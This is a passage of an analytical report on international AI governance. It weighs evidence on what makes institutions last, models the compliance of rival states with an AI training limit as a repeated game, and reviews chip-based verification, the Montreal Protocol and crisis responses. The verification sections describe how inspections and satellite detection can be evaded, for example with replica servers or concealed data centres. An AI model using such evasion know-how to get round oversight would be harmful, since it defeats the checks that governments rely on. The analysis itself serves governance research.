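| AI summits | A new host each time | None | Both states and the companies, with some refusals to sign | Little, except in the bodies they created | Survived every change of host | Stalled on frontier AI; the bodies they created still work |
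| Company pledges | Companies; the White House for its accord | None; companies can rewrite them | Mostly American companies | Model tests, shared warnings and outside evaluators | Seoul commitments lost momentum after Paris | Mixed; the Frontier Model Forum is close to consolidated |
| UN panel and Dialogue | The UN, with no new budget | Review possible from September 2027 | China voted for the panel, the US against | Panel reports and briefs | New Secretary-General in January 2027 | Active, in a first term |
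| US–China talks | The two governments | No published term | Both states | None known | First dialogue lapsed after Biden left | First ended; second too new to judge |

The Mine Ban Treaty is the only clearly consolidated case, and neither the United States nor China has joined it. The World AI Cooperation Organization is not in the table because there is no sign yet that its founding agreement has taken effect.

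An initiative must have both staff and money to count as "consolidated", so the last column cannot show that they help an initiative last. A fairer test is whether bodies with staff are more likely to keep going at all.

### A permanent secretariat

The best statistical evidence comes from *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020). They sampled 150 organisations from a list of 534 intergovernmental organisations, mostly at random within each region and policy field. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and nine had merged into another body. They then estimated how various characteristics affected an organisation's risk of dying in a given year, if it had survived until then.

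Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were much less likely to die. The estimate for 1945 to 2014 implies that a large secretariat cut the yearly risk of death by about 90 per cent, although the margin of error is wide enough that the true figure could be nearer 40 per cent. Wars between members, shifts in power and falling national incomes had no statistically significant effect, but the sample included only 36 deaths, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

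Staff can help an organisation survive by brokering compromises or finding it new tasks or money. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more, and kept working. The staff of the International AI Safety Report would find this harder, because they work for the government that pays for it.

Only four of the large organisations in the sample ceased to exist. Three, including the League of Nations, did so because of German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO was competing with it, which makes it a more useful warning for AI bodies.

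The finding on staff is probably somewhat exaggerated. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They classed an organisation without exact numbers as small if historical sources gave no hint of a large staff. Failed organisations tend to leave fewer records, so they may have classed some large ones as small. Every organisation in the sample had some kind of secretariat, so the study cannot show how organisations without one fare. The Mine Ban Treaty's support unit would count as a small secretariat.

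Among the cases here, the bodies that grew out of the AI summits best support the claim that initiatives with their own staff last longer. The work on risk thresholds had no staff of its own and disappeared within a year. The safety institutes and the scientific report had staff and survived, though they faced the same change of government in Washington.

Pugwash fits this pattern worst, because it started with a committee and no staff yet has lasted nearly 70 years. But national academies did much of the work a secretariat would have done.

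### The case for informal bodies

Many governments deliberately do without a secretariat. In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2011) describe bodies such as the G20, in which states meet repeatedly and share an expectation about the purpose but have no founding treaty or independent staff. States choose this form when they want speed, flexibility, control over sensitive information or weaker enforcement. It also suits them when they are unsure what other governments want, because they can look for common ground without risking much. Vabulas and Snidal developed the argument in a 2013 article.

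Vabulas and Snidal regard informal bodies as institutions in their own right. Some never become formal, and trying to formalise them could damage what already works. They also acknowledge that complex problems may need more administration than an informal body can supply, and that some states use informal bodies to prevent stronger ones from being founded. That tactic is a reason for caution when a government proposes voluntary AI commitments in place of a treaty.

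*The Supply of Informal International Governance* (Manulak and Snidal) counts 27 informal bodies in 1990 and more than 140 about three decades later, while the number of formal organisations rose only from 320 to 340. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) finds that 32 per cent of 149 informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal ones. One of these informal security bodies, the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003, has no legal status, staff or headquarters, but its membership has grown sevenfold and it has organised significant seizures of weapons shipments.

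The same paper calls informal bodies "remarkably durable". The G7 grew out of a 1975 summit at Rambouillet, in France, that its organisers meant to hold only once. But Vabulas and Snidal warn that their list may favour established bodies, which are better documented. A group that met twice in 1985 and then stopped could easily be missing, and such omissions would make informal bodies look more durable than they are.

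These findings can be reconciled with the evidence on staff, because informal bodies still have clerical work, and a member usually does it. Australia and France, for example, host the yearly meetings of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls. The AI summits have no such regular arrangement. They also struggle to meet the other part of the definition, a shared expectation about purpose, because their purpose has changed with almost every host. A treaty would not necessarily give them a stable purpose, and a small group of governments could do so without one.

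### Mandates that expire

An end date is supposed to make members decide whether to renew a body or let it end. The autonomous weapons talks are the best example, since their mandate has expired several times and states have had to agree on a new one each time. But renewal also let states put off the decision that mattered. Two more years of talks required little of governments, and probably none wanted to be blamed for ending them.

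The Seoul promise on risk thresholds is the case that least fits the idea that an end date forces members to make a choice. Its deadline was the Paris summit, which passed without ministers renewing or withdrawing the promise, and nobody had to put the question to a vote. An end date seems to force a choice only when the work will stop unless members act and a meeting has to deal with the matter.

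If the General Assembly makes no decision about the UN's panel and Dialogue in the session that opens in September 2027, supporters could argue that both bodies continue, while opponents could deny them staff, arguing that they lack authority.

Debre and Dijkstra found that end dates had no significant effect on survival. This is weak evidence, because their measure combined end dates with ordinary procedures for amending a treaty. They also report that only about a quarter of the organisations lacked provisions on amendment or withdrawal, so there was little variation to study.

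An initiative can also end while parts of it continue elsewhere. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that states had terminated and found that legal arrangements or assets continued elsewhere in 21 cases. The International Institute of Agriculture, for example, was absorbed into the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The AI summits have less to pass on than these organisations did. If they stopped, a successor would be left with some declarations and a list of contacts, though it could also take over the network of testing institutes.

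### Consensus and the great powers

The autonomous weapons talks are also the best example of the tradeoff in deciding by consensus. The United States and Russia stay because they can block anything they dislike, so the talks decide very little. The Mine Ban Treaty's founders chose not to require consensus and got a treaty, but the largest military powers did not sign it.

The Nuclear Security Summits fit neither part of this pattern well. Russia stayed away from the last summit even though it could have blocked the communiqué, and governments made hundreds of pledges individually or in groups (known as "gift baskets"), where nobody had a veto.

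This design is attractive for AI, but it suits some tasks better than others. A country can ship out its uranium, test models or set up an incident office whether or not its neighbours do the same. A limit on model capabilities is harder to put in a gift basket, because a developer that accepts it may fall behind one that does not.

A veto does not guarantee participation. The military AI summits asked only for voluntary support, but the United States and China both declined to sign the 2026 text. The United States stayed in the UN process even after losing the vote on the scientific panel in February 2026, and sent an adviser to the Dialogue in July. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue could bind it, so attending carried little risk.

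In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, 60 organisations allowed majority voting, and 12 of those died, after 15 years on average. Organisations with majority voting faced a higher risk of dying at first than those that decided by consensus, and a lower risk after roughly a decade. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions may need time to settle. If so, a new AI body that regularly outvoted Washington or Beijing would be most at risk in its first years, but 12 deaths are weak evidence for a general rule.

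### Broad agendas

The AI summits are a clear example of an initiative with a broad agenda keeping its members but losing its purpose, since they have gained signatories while dropping risk from the main statement.

The clearest counterexample is the Mine Ban Treaty, which covers a single type of weapon and has about 160 member states. Another narrow agreement, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, succeeded in phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Velasco and colleagues attribute part of that success to its clearly defined scope. A narrow agreement can therefore attract many countries if each has a reason to join. Countries with minefields wanted help clearing them, whereas an agreement that only restrains AI developers offers most countries fewer direct benefits.

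A broad mandate may still help a body survive. Debre and Dijkstra report that single-task organisations were more likely to cease to exist than general-purpose ones, perhaps because a general-purpose body can move on to a new problem. This result is fragile because it was statistically significant in only one of the seven versions of their analysis. A single-task body may also close because it has completed its task, which would not indicate a flaw in its design.

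### Which treaties achieve their aims

An agreement's survival matters little if the agreement changes nothing. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies of treaties' effects and combines the results of the 82 better ones. The studies covered treaties on trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, maritime issues and security. Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended.

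In the other five fields, the researchers compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement was linked to better results. Treaties tended to have weaker effects when more countries negotiated them, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman. They suspect that each extra country brings another objection, which the drafters accommodate by softening the text.

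This is discouraging for most AI initiatives, which rely heavily on published frameworks, outside reviews and reports. It also gives some support to the idea of a small core group for frontier AI. But the study covers treaties between states, and companies may respond to publicity differently from governments. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

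The average also has exceptions. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed tens of millions of mines, although the treaty has no inspectors and prescribes no sanctions. The five members that left did so legally, so a penalty for breaking the rules would not have kept them in.

The measured effects were also larger around the time of signing than at later legal stages such as ratification, which is relevant to open letters and summits. The researchers think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. If they are right, a summit can have some benefit before any text becomes binding, but the result is no reason to expect that benefit to last without further work.

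### Is design a cause or a symptom?

All this evidence is open to the same objection: states may be more likely to give an organisation staff, money and firm rules when they already agree. If so, these features are signs of agreement, and adding them to a weak body would not save it.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the classic version of this argument. It answers scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaty commitments with very little enforcement and concluded that enforcement hardly matters.

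They compare these scholars to a school board member who has cut her district's music budget. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a neighbouring one that kept its funding. Both orchestras make about the same small number, although hers now rehearses 75 per cent less. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her orchestra switched to easier pieces.

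States also choose which agreements to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow agreements can have excellent compliance with almost no enforcement.

In one example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. To deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, each must be ready to suspend cooperation for two rounds. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of ending cooperation for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but deeper agreements generally need stronger enforcement.

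By this standard, several of the more successful AI initiatives have taken on easy tasks. In the New Delhi Declaration, signatories take note of various matters. The Frontier Model Forum shares warnings that its members mostly want to receive, and the safety institutes have run their joint tests on models that anyone can download. The survival of these initiatives is weak evidence about whether the same arrangements could sustain a limit on training.

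The objection also applies to the statistics. Debre and Dijkstra accept that organisations may be strong because major powers invest in them, and claim only that staff and survival are related. Hoffman's result on enforcement has a similar weakness, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

A few cases partly answer the objection, because their design changed while much else stayed the same. In 1996, governments negotiating by consensus adopted a weak protocol on landmines. In 1997, many of the same governments adopted a complete ban under different rules, though their views on mines had not changed that much in a year and a half. Canada's process let the governments that already agreed go ahead, but it did not persuade those that objected.

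A second comparison comes from nuclear security, where the contact group became dormant but members of the amended convention still held the review conference it required. Because the two dealt with the same subject and shared many members, the contrast suggests that a legal duty to meet can keep talks going when enthusiasm fades. However, states that ratified the convention had shown more commitment than those that only endorsed the group's principles, which may also explain the difference.

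The comparison between the AI safety institutes and the Seoul thresholds offers similar but weaker evidence that staffing helps an initiative survive. Testing public models is much easier to agree on than setting limits, which may be why governments gave it staff.

The table's ten initiatives are too few to separate the effects of the five or more ways they differ. They were chosen because they are well known or offer a useful precedent for AI, so the table omits proposals that failed with little notice. All the AI initiatives date from 2023 or later. The cases can show that a claim about design has exceptions and how a particular rule changed a particular result, but not how often that rule would have the same effect.

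Better evidence would come from a change in an initiative's design that was unrelated to how much governments agreed. A general UN budget cut might provide one, if it took staff away from the Dialogue while governments' interest in AI stayed the same.

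## How rivalry, verification and crises affect survival

An agreement that places few demands on its members can survive with a small staff and regular meetings. A real limit on frontier AI would require much more, because each side could gain by secretly breaking it. Whether rivals comply depends largely on how much a violator gains and how soon the other side finds out.

### Why rivals would keep a limit

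Suppose two countries agree to limit the AI models they train, and each decides again in every period, perhaps every six months, whether to comply. Game theorists call this a repeated game. In each period a country gets one of three payoffs:

- R if both countries comply;
- T, for temptation, if it breaks the limit while the other complies;
- P if both ignore the limit.

T is greater than R, and R is greater than P. Each government values the next period at d times the present one, where d is between 0 and 1. A low d can mean that a government is impatient or doubts that it will still be in office. The other country takes k periods to detect a breach and then stops cooperating for good.

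1. A country that always complies gets R now and faces the same future again from the next period on, weighted by d. If V is the value of the whole stream, then V = R + dV, so V = R/(1 − d).
2. A cheat gets T for k periods. Getting T for ever would be worth T/(1 − d), and the part after the first k periods would be worth d^k times that. The first k periods are therefore worth T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d).
3. After detection the cheat gets P for ever, which is worth d^k × P/(1 − d) today.
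4. Compliance pays if R/(1 − d) is at least as large as the cheat's total. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R = 3 and P = 1, the table shows how high d must be.

| Payoff from cheating | Detection after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| T = 11 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

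A government with a d of 0.9 would keep the limit if detection took up to six periods when T is 5, but only up to two when T is 11. Either slow detection or a decisive lead can destroy an agreement. If a government could win the whole contest before anyone noticed it cheating, it would never be punished, so no value of d would be high enough. Even when d is high enough, two governments that expect each other to cheat will both ignore the limit.

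Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a pause in AI development would become harder to police as it went on. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both freeze their models, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a follower that secretly restarts needs less time to catch up the longer the pause has lasted. It needs 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has to detect the breach and respond within that time.

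In Gan's main example, the two governments remain willing for about 19 months to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to about 32 months, and doubling the cost prevents the pause from starting. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these durations are not forecasts. They are less useful than the result that an agreement can weaken while both sides comply and the visible gap between them stays the same. Agreements also weaken faster when the two sides are nearly equal. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

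### What the simple game leaves out

Accidents that hurt both sides could change the result most. Suppose an open race risks a disaster, so that P falls from 1 to −3. With T = 5 and detection after one period, the required d drops from 0.50 to 0.25. If even one country's cheating were dangerous enough to push T below R, a country that trusted its rival to comply would have no reason to cheat.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent humans at every mental task. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) grants for the sake of argument that the first country to build it could dominate the others. It still argues that a race would raise the risks of losing control of AI, of its misuse and of preventive war, and that the likely winner would suffer from these too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes such races as trust dilemmas, in which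 each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also show restraint. Verification can supply that confidence without changing either side's payoffs.

This only helps if governments believe in the danger, and Trump still talks about superintelligence as a race that somebody wins. The more dangerous a race seems, the less credible the threat to restart it as punishment. When Gan assumes an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breach, so its threat to restart has no deterrent effect for the first six months.

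The game also has only two players. With many countries, ending the agreement would punish those that complied along with the one that cheated, and each country might wait for another to respond. Governments do not fully control the companies inside their borders, and in July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done. Countries also have to guess at one another's payoffs and conduct. Under the game's rule, a single false alarm would end cooperation permanently, so a lasting agreement needs time for explanations and penalties short of ending the agreement.

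### What inspectors could check now

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but frontier AI needs so much computing hardware that others can detect it, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains.

The most mature verification method is to visit a data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and lists physical inspection among those that governments could use today. But replicas can fool inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers.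 The paper advises inspectors to check that the machines run.

Remote checks are cheaper. In one such check, a server at a known location sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. This works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it can't locate chips that are being shipped or stored. Avellar and Grunewald expect that such methods could be in place within about a year. However, they have American export controls in mind, under which the seller can make cooperation a condition of sale. Under a treaty between rivals, the United States would have to let foreign inspectors into its own data centres.

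New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, produces almost all advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Existing chips are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller owners, but perhaps a million have no known owner.

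A hidden data centre may be detectable from its size, cooling equipment and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most sites with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. One with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if its owner deliberately conceals it. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

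GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A site with 10,000 H100s could perform that many in about two months if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second. That is well short of the frontier in 2026, but as methods improve, the same chips will be able to produce more capable models.

A lower limit on computing power is harder to verify by satellite. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would stop the advance towards superintelligence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, it would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. That threshold is about 600 times smaller than what satellites reliably find, so monitoring would have to rely on chip records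 and informants.

### What they could not check

An inspector who sees 50,000 chips running cannot easily tell whether they are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Patterns in power and network use offer clues. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator who disguises the work.

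Better tools would record what the chips compute without revealing a company's code. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest fitting monitoring devices in data centres and sending the encrypted records to a neutral data centre that both sides have checked. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI weapons even then.

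*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six verification approaches, three of which rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three could start sooner than the others because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff.

Even a perfect record of computation would not show that a model is safe. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no equally accepted measurement of harm, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. A treaty that limited the number of training operations could still allow dangerous models if developers learned to build the same abilities with fewer operations.

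The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Inspecting data centres that serve both armies and paying customers would constantly raise this fear. Technology only partly explains why no such limit exists. Governments could begin inspecting the largest data centres with present methods, but neither the United States nor China has offered to admit the other's inspectors.

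### How the Montreal Protocol changed incentives

A treaty can also make joining more attractive and staying out more costly. The 1987 Montreal Protocol did this for ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

Members agreed to stop trading in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A producer that stayed out would lose another export market each time a country joined, and an importer would lose its suppliers. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should help pay for the change. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

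The largest producer, the American company DuPont, also changed its position. It had long opposed regulation, but it endorsed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. By then the scientific evidence had become stronger. DuPont also had reason to fear strict American rules that did not bind its foreign competitors, and could hope to sell more expensive substitutes. It is hard to say which of these mattered most.

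In the game, the trade rule lowered the payoff from staying outside, and the fund raised R for poorer members. Substitutes reduced what producers could gain from cheating. Every UN member had joined the treaty by 2009. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their own terms make it worthwhile to join and comply.

The Montreal Protocol survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. Detection had taken more than five years, yet no other member resumed making CFCs in retaliation, because by then none would have gained anything by doing so.

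Belfield proposes a similar trade rule for AI. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Because so few companies make these chips, the rule would put strong pressure on most countries, but very little on the United States, whose companies design them. China might accept some limits in return for chips, but the American government has been tightening its chip controls instead.

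The comparison with CFCs also fails in other ways. DuPont could sell a different chemical that kept food just as cold, but a company that gives up a more capable model has no substitute to offer. Making CFCs gave no country a military advantage. Scientists can also sample the atmosphere to learn how much CFC the world emits, whatever governments declare, while secret training leaves no such trace.

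### Chernobyl and the notification convention

A crisis can also change incentives quickly. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, members of the IAEA adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later. The convention requires its members to immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, about any accident that may send radioactive material across a border.

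The IAEA already had staff, members from both Cold War blocs and voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, published the year before. Experts drafted the convention in only about four weeks. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for a warning system in May. The subject was also easy, since reporting an accident does not require anyone to run a reactor differently. A treaty on reactor safety took until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports.

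### Do shocks create institutions?

Baker and colleagues cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a severe threat can bring quick cooperation, even between rivals. After the 2001 attacks, cooperation came through an existing body, the UN Security Council, which within 17 days ordered all states to act against the financing of terrorism. The IAEA also changed after a shock, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Its inspectors had concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and the agency later began to assess everything it could learn about a country.

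Crises have sometimes led to new institutions. Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency about a year after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, though they placed it within the OECD. American nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants nine months after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In both cases, a fairly small group with a common interest could act without its rivals.

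Agreement can take years even after a major shock and with an experienced agency in place. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the Covid-19 outbreak began. People also tend to remember the disasters that led to treaties and forget those that did not, which makes crises seem more likely to produce treaties than they are.

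The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test of how a crisis affects AI coordination. Most of what followed relied on existing people and organisations. The evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI came from established organisations, and China had already announced the dialogue with the United States in May. The White House accord was new, but it created no international body. Finland and Norway asked states to explore founding one, but no government has yet done so.

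The attack probably sped up some of this, but its effect is hard to isolate because models were becoming more capable at the same time and researchers were leaving Anthropic with public warnings. The attack was a much smaller shock than Chernobyl, so it is weak evidence of what governments would do after an AI disaster that killed people.

By early December 2026, almost five months after the attack, no government appears to have proposed a convention on AI incidents. Unlike nuclear power in 1986, AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The US-China channel covers only those two countries, the network of AI institutes leaves out China, and the UN's panel only writes reports. After a worse accident, governments could probably agree within months on a duty to warn one another, but they would first have to decide who receives the warnings. A limit on training would take longer, because the tools to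 verify what data centres compute are still years away.
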